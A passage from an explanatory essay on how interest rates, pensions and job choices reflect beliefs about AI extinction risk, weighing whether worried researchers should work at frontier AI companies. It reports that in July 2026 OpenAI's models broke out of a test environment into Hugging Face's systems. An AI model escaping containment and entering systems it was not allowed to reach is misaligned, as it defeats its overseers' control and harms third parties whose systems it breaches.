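4. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend.

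A standard formula puts this into numbers. The real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation, is roughly:

impatience + yearly chance of extinction + gamma × yearly growth in consumption

Jones used gamma to measure how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If gamma is 2 and people will be 2% richer next year, an extra dollar will be worth about 4% less to them. The table assumes a gamma of 2 and impatience of 1% a year. Actual rates are lower than those in the table, so the differences between the rows matter more than the levels.

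| What lenders expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth and no risk of extinction | 5% |
| 2% growth, 8% risk of extinction spread over ten years | 5.8% |
| 2% growth, 8% risk of extinction spread until 2100 | 5.1% |
| 10% growth and no risk of extinction | 21% |

Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates have historically correlated with later economic growth, as the theory predicts. They then put a well-known set of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive into a standard growth model, which implied much higher rates than the market's. They concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the idea of transformative AI within ten years. Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were also low. So either such AI is further away than many researchers think, or the markets are badly wrong.

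Interest rates are much better evidence of whether investors expect rapid growth than of whether they see a several percent chance of catastrophe. If investors expected 10% growth, the effect on rates would be easy to see. An 8% risk spread until 2100, as the example respondent expects, would raise rates by only about a tenth of a percentage point even if every investor believed in it, which is too little to pick out from everything else that moves them. AI researchers also own a tiny share of the world's savings, so rates would barely move even if all of them were terrified.

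Investors who expect doom have little reason to correct the market. They could borrow heavily at today's low rates, but they will have only a few years to enjoy the money if they are right, and will have to pay it back if they are wrong. Betting on plenty has a milder version of the same problem, since the winnings matter less when everyone is rich. Either bet is more attractive if other investors change their minds and move the price before the outcome arrives.

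Several replies question whether powerful AI would raise rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth consisted mostly of new products, such as a treatment that adds fifty healthy years, people might save more now to afford them. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model that allows for differences between people, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. This can happen, for example, if AI makes the owners of risky investments rich while everyone else expects to become poorer, and so saves more and accepts a low return in exchange for safety.

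In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied how investors in US government bonds reacted to major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 30 days between November 2022 and December 2025. The bonds' yields, or yearly returns, fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

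So investors do seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what the simple formula predicts. By that formula, the average release made them expect 0.049 percentage points less growth a year, or lowered the yearly probability they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. The second reading is hard to believe as a full explanation, because if the falls were permanent and added up over 30 releases, investors must have started with a yearly probability of almost 3%. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other possibilities, including that AI makes wealthy people richer and they save more, or that it improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

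In March 2026, it was still unclear why interest rates didn't yet reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth, a question Halperin discussed in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### Savings and children

The same reasoning applies to one person's pension. Suppose a researcher divides a fixed sum between spending now and in retirement, earns no interest, isn't impatient and gets the same benefit from every doubling of their spending. With no risk from AI, they save half. If there is an 8% chance that everyone will die before the researcher retires, retirement spending counts for 92% as much, and they should save 0.92 ÷ 1.92, or 47.9%, of the sum.

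| Chance that the savings turn out to be useless | Share to save |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' risk of extinction) | 49.9% |
| 8% (the example respondent's) | 47.9% |
| 28% (extinction, or so much wealth that savings don't matter) | 41.9% |
| 50% | 33.3% |

Someone with the superforecasters' estimate and someone with the example respondent's would have almost the same pension. The respondent's hope could affect their savings more than their fear does, because the fourth row adds the 20% chance they give to an extremely good future. If they think AI might take their job before they retire, they may decide to save more than half after all. Still paying into a pension would be no reason to call the respondent's 8% insincere.

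Family plans are even harder to interpret. A couple might decide against having children because they fear AI, because housing is expensive or because they never wanted any. Another couple with the same view of AI might have children because they think a 92% chance of avoiding the worst is good enough.

### Why actions are weak evidence

An action is evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to act that way than people who don't. Suppose 90% of researchers who consider the risk negligible keep working on AI, and so do 85% of those who put it at 8%. If an observer thinks a researcher is equally likely to be in either group, learning that the researcher still works on AI should lower the observer's estimate that the researcher is worried from 50% to 48.6%. Resigning in protest would be much stronger evidence of worry, because few people who think the risk is negligible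 would do it.

Many worried researchers keep working partly because they don't think they can change the outcome by themselves. If a thousand other people could fill a researcher's job, leaving it may have almost no effect on the risk. It then makes sense to ask a government to act, since a government can do something about the problem and an employee can't. Staying in the job is therefore weaker evidence against a researcher's stated worry, but it doesn't show that the worry is sincere, because researchers who aren't worried stay too.

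Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses the choice of whether to let AI systems start designing their own successors when a rival faces the same choice. It argues that people don't yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

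A company's excuse that competition forces it to continue is hard to check, because it depends on how little the company's departure would lower the risk. In the invented race between two companies described earlier, staying in was worth −34 to each company, and dropping out alone was worth −60, because the rival would continue and still have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival racing alone had only a 3% chance, dropping out would be worth −30, and the company should leave. The company also has an obvious interest in believing that its departure would barely lower the risk.

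Actions that require little sacrifice are a better test, because competition is no excuse for failing to take them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement and suggested that companies start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Companies could do much of that work without slowing down.

Companies' promises can also be revealing when they specify what would make the company stop. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk, and the company has promised to halt development at that level until its controls improve. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and several outside experts told Fortune that this might have crossed the threshold. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. But at the end of July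 the company had not confirmed whether its models had reached the threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was keeping its promise or had decided that the promise didn't apply.

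## Choosing where to work when the risk is several percent

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave human extinction at least a 10% chance and called that figure "ridiculously high". Hubinger and Nanda both stayed in their jobs.

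### The reasons they gave

Coxon is leaving the AI industry after three years of training large models, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they are under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build this kind of AI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought people sometimes used an exaggerated fear of OpenAI or China to justify continuing.

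Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about later ones. He has also called Anthropic "very good", adding that readers should allow for his working there. Stanciuc's explanation is that Hubinger accepts the argument Coxon rejected, that stopping would only hand the lead to someone less careful. That is plausible, but Hubinger's reply to Coxon was about the danger and the company's efforts, and didn't make that argument.

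Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, said more directly that he stays because he hopes his work will make an extinction-level outcome less likely. Nanda's remark, from a video described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, is about the size of the risk, not his career. Someone who finds a 10% risk intolerable could see that as a reason to leave a company or to work there on lowering the risk.

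Coxon and Hubinger differ partly in the work they did. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which developers build a model's basic abilities from huge amounts of data. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours considers building ever larger models the work most likely to bring dangerous AI closer. It recommends against jobs whose main effect is to speed up AI development, but considers alignment research at the same companies a promising option. By that standard, Coxon was right to leave and Hubinger may be right to stay.

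It doesn't explain everyone, though. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face partly by luck.

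### One person's share of the risk

In the earlier example, 10,000 people together lowered the risk of extinction from 8% to 7%, an average share of one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected lives each, far more than most people could hope to save in any other job. (If 3 of the 8 percentage points stand for a future in which people survive under the control of machines, and the work lowers every part of the risk equally, the figure is 5,000.)

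But a person choosing a job needs to know what changes if they take it, and the average doesn't show that. The first people in a field usually pick the most useful projects. Suppose the whole reduction came as the field grew from 100 people to 10,000, and each doubling lowered the risk by the same amount. The last person to join then adds only about a fifth of the average, or 1,700 lives. (Returns can also increase. The vote that passes a safety law is worth more than the votes before it.)

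Somebody else might also have done the job. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the employer would have hired a runner-up who is 90% as good, and a 20% chance that the post would have stayed empty. The person hired then adds 0.8 × 10% + 20%, or 28%, of the job's value, which leaves about 490 lives. 80,000 Hours thinks people make too much of this point. Companies pay high salaries and hire quickly, which suggests they are short of talent, so another candidate probably increases the amount of work done. A runner-up who loses one safety job may also take another, which would restore much of the value subtracted here.

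The largest correction is for work that brings the danger closer. Suppose powerful AI is five years away, 10,000 people are building it, and a workforce 1% larger would bring it 0.2% closer. One extra builder then brings it forward by about 53 minutes. If each year of preparation lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, losing those 53 minutes adds 6,400 expected deaths. Safety research can also speed up AI, though by less, because companies can sell a model more easily when it does what people want. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. This made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. If a safety researcher speeds up progress a tenth as much as a builder, that speedup adds 640 expected deaths.

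| Correction | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Average share | 8,000 |
| After diminishing returns | 1,700 |
| After allowing for a runner-up | 490 |
| After a speed-up one-twentieth of a builder's | 170 |
| After a speed-up one-tenth of a builder's | −150 |

I made up most of these inputs, so the totals matter less than how they change.

The sign of the last two rows doesn't depend on the size of the risk. If the risk were 0.8% instead of 8%, the benefits and harms would both be a tenth as large, but whether each job does good or harm would stay the same. Two people can therefore agree on which job is better even if their estimates of the risk differ tenfold. They can also both put the risk at 8% and disagree about whether a job saves lives or leads to more deaths.

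### The case for working inside

Many people who fear AI and still join a frontier company rely on an argument like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever one company or employee does.
2. It will be safer if careful people are among those building it.
3. An employee can influence what the company does.
4. So a careful person does more good inside than outside.

Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step estimate of the risk appeared earlier, gives the fullest defence of working at an AI company despite the risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains his decision to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's AI, Claude, should behave. He gives AI a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future and thinks Anthropic itself could cause the disaster. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. One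 reader replied that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

Carlsmith doesn't think cures and economic growth justify building superintelligence with today's knowledge, so for him the only good excuse is that others would build it anyway. But every company can say this about the others. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination, and that people doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

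Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so they wouldn't match Anthropic's restraint. But even if someone else would build the technology, they might build it later. One commenter on a proposal for a researchers' walkout estimated that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. If he is right, a careful company that stopped alone could delay the technology by a few months at most. Whether that delay is worth giving up a leading position depends on how much people would get done in that time. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

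There is some evidence that a careful company can influence other companies for the better. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 requiring stronger safeguards as its models gain more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and DeepMind created similar policies within a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. Safety researchers at these companies also get stronger models and more computing power than they would elsewhere.

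Critics doubt that the care survives competition. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers point out that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. This reversal weakens the evidence from 2023, because it shows that a company can set an example and later abandon part of it.

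A risk of several percent doesn't settle where anyone should work, because an unsafe company can still be safer than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what is needed. Carlsmith feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admits that a fair comparison would include what its staff would do instead. He also thinks a person can do good at a company that does harm overall. 80,000 Hours agrees for some jobs. It thinks protecting a powerful model from thieves probably helps however responsible its owner is, but working in communications at an irresponsible company doesn't.

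The evidence on employees' influence is mixed. *What should you do next?*, an 80,000 Hours page for people wondering how to help, reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and got meaningful clarifications and commitments. But OpenAI also publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Several senior members left in spring 2024, reportedly because the team hadn't received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who also left that year, told Reuters that it had become harder to shape the technology's direction from inside.

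80,000 Hours says that the hope of changing a company's culture shouldn't be a big reason to join. Influence may still matter at a few important moments, for instance if staff find evidence of danger and have to persuade their managers to publish it. But 80,000 Hours also warns that such influence "may disappear soon", so an employee who plans to spend ten years gaining it may be too late.

Someone who accepts all this still has to consider what other work they could do. The reader who thought Carlsmith's post justified not working at Anthropic suggested that Carlsmith could have a large impact as a lobbyist or diplomat working towards an international treaty. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. He also acknowledges two drawbacks the argument leaves out. Anthropic employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, so a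 mistake in its thinking could spread through much of the field. The public may also take it as a sign that a company is safe when someone well known for worrying about AI joins it.

### The advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours summarises its advice on working at frontier AI companies as "it's complicated". It thinks such a company is the best place for some people who want to reduce the risk, particularly in safety research, information security and the design of release policies. It tells readers to avoid most other jobs there, including building more powerful models, sales and fundraising, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them succeed.

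The advice for people who join is mostly about staying able to leave. They should save money, keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company, and notice if a manager moves them from safety to other work. Some companies have suggested other roles to people applying for safety jobs. They should also judge a company by its spending and contracts more than by what its staff say, since people who doubt the company's decisions are less likely to work there.

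80,000 Hours last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, so its comparison of companies predates the break-ins of 2026 and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This connection, which 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote, is a reason to check the guide's advice about Anthropic against other sources, but the general rule about avoiding work that mainly speeds up AI development doesn't obviously favour any employer.

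### Working elsewhere

Governments, nonprofits and universities now offer many jobs in AI safety. Jade Leung went from OpenAI to the British government's AI Security Institute, where she is chief technology officer. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. Compared with employees of AI companies, people in these jobs are less likely to speed up AI and have no shares to protect, but they usually earn less and have less access to the newest models.

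They may also be better placed to argue for limits on the companies. Carlsmith considers such limits extremely important but doesn't want everyone to work on them, because a pause is only useful if somebody uses it to learn how to make AI safe. He also thinks companies can help by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. That depends on their willingness, and he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic badly hurting its own business.

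Most AI researchers work neither on safety nor on the most advanced models. Someone who builds a system for reading medical scans adds little to the risk, and 80,000 Hours lists such companies among its alternatives. Work on frontier models is harder for a worried person to justify, but an optimist can argue for it. If successful AI would prevent nearly all deaths, as Bostrom thinks it might, the extra builder who brings it forward by 53 minutes also saves about 5,700 people who would otherwise have died waiting for it. That offsets most of the 6,400 lives lost to the higher risk. If safety progress were slightly slower, or the starting risk slightly lower, the builder would save more lives than are lost. The argument is much weaker for someone who also counts future generations.

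An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours defends such work differently. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges the field by only one part in 6,000, while that person may learn enough to lead an important area of safety later. But a small share of an enormous harm can still be large, as with the builder's 6,400 lives, and each of the 6,000 could use the same argument to excuse their own work. 80,000 Hours is similarly wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical work, but doesn't rule it out completely.

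### Leaving, alone or together

A resignation can draw public attention to a warning as well as remove a worker. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, his post reached 6 million. The blog attributes the difference to replies from senior people still at the companies who agreed with Coxon. If so, his departure drew attention partly because Hubinger and others had stayed and could confirm what he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities, and Amodei's plan doesn't involve halting training.

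Few resignations will get that much attention, and a researcher who expects theirs to go unnoticed may see no point in it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers instead sign a pledge to stop improving AI's abilities for a set number of months. The pledge would take effect only if enough people at every leading company signed. A website would show how many had signed at each company without naming the companies, and would keep the signatories' names secret until the target was reached. Nobody would have to act alone, and unlike an ordinary open letter, the pledge would show how many researchers were willing to give something up.

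The proposal also lists what keeps people from quitting their jobs. Some don't have the savings to go without pay. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied abroad, and those on an H-1B work visa have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their job. Researchers in China may face worse than dismissal.

### Who joins, and what they stand to gain

People who already fear AI are more likely to go into safety work, which helps explain the safety leaders' high estimates. This selection has shaped companies too. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 and started Anthropic, partly over differences about safety. But learning about AI risk can also raise a person's estimate. Carlsmith spent much of a year working out the most promising plan he could for making superintelligence safe, and says the work made him more pessimistic. He was already worried when he began, so his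 case shows only that someone can enter the field worried and become more worried by studying it.

Money, however, can be a reason to stay, even if it doesn't change what anyone believes about the risk. Suppose an employee would lose $1 million in shares by leaving, and leaving would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. At the $10 million that Jones uses for the value of a life, the employee's own gain in safety is worth $10. A purely selfish person would stay, even if they honestly estimated the risk at 8%. Only concern for other people could make leaving worthwhile, because the same reduction in risk would save 8,000 lives worldwide in expectation.

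Examples of this pressure are easier to find than measurements of it. 80,000 Hours reports that some people at AI companies stay longer than they think they should because of the pay. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so money didn't decide the matter for him, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. As for status, current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind told Palisade Research, the nonprofit that collected Nanda's video, that companies celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. These employees agreed to appear in a project about the dangers of AI, so it probably leaves out colleagues who feel differently.

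Marks says that the more senior an employee of an AI company is, the more concerned they tend to be. This is his impression, not a survey result, and senior people may have more information or may have joined early because they were worried. It still counts against the idea that pay and status strongly encourage optimism, since senior employees have the most of both. A large shareholding might instead affect what people do about a risk they openly admit, for example by making the argument that somebody else would build the technology anyway seem more convincing than it is.

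A person's colleagues can also change their estimate of the risk. Several people warned 80,000 Hours about this, and Carlsmith has made plans to guard against it. He set out his main views in public before joining Anthropic, intends to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, and arranged to write freely about AI as long as he speaks only for himself (Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there). He also wants to be able to afford to leave, and to afford a fall in the value of the company's shares. But he didn't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might be right.

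Carlsmith's precautions would make it easier to notice that he had changed his mind, but they wouldn't explain why. If his estimate fell to 3% after two years at Anthropic, he might have learned something reassuring or just got used to the place. Comparing people who joined a company with people who turned down an offer would help, if both groups gave estimates before deciding and again two years later. Even then, those who accepted might have been more open to reassurance from the start.
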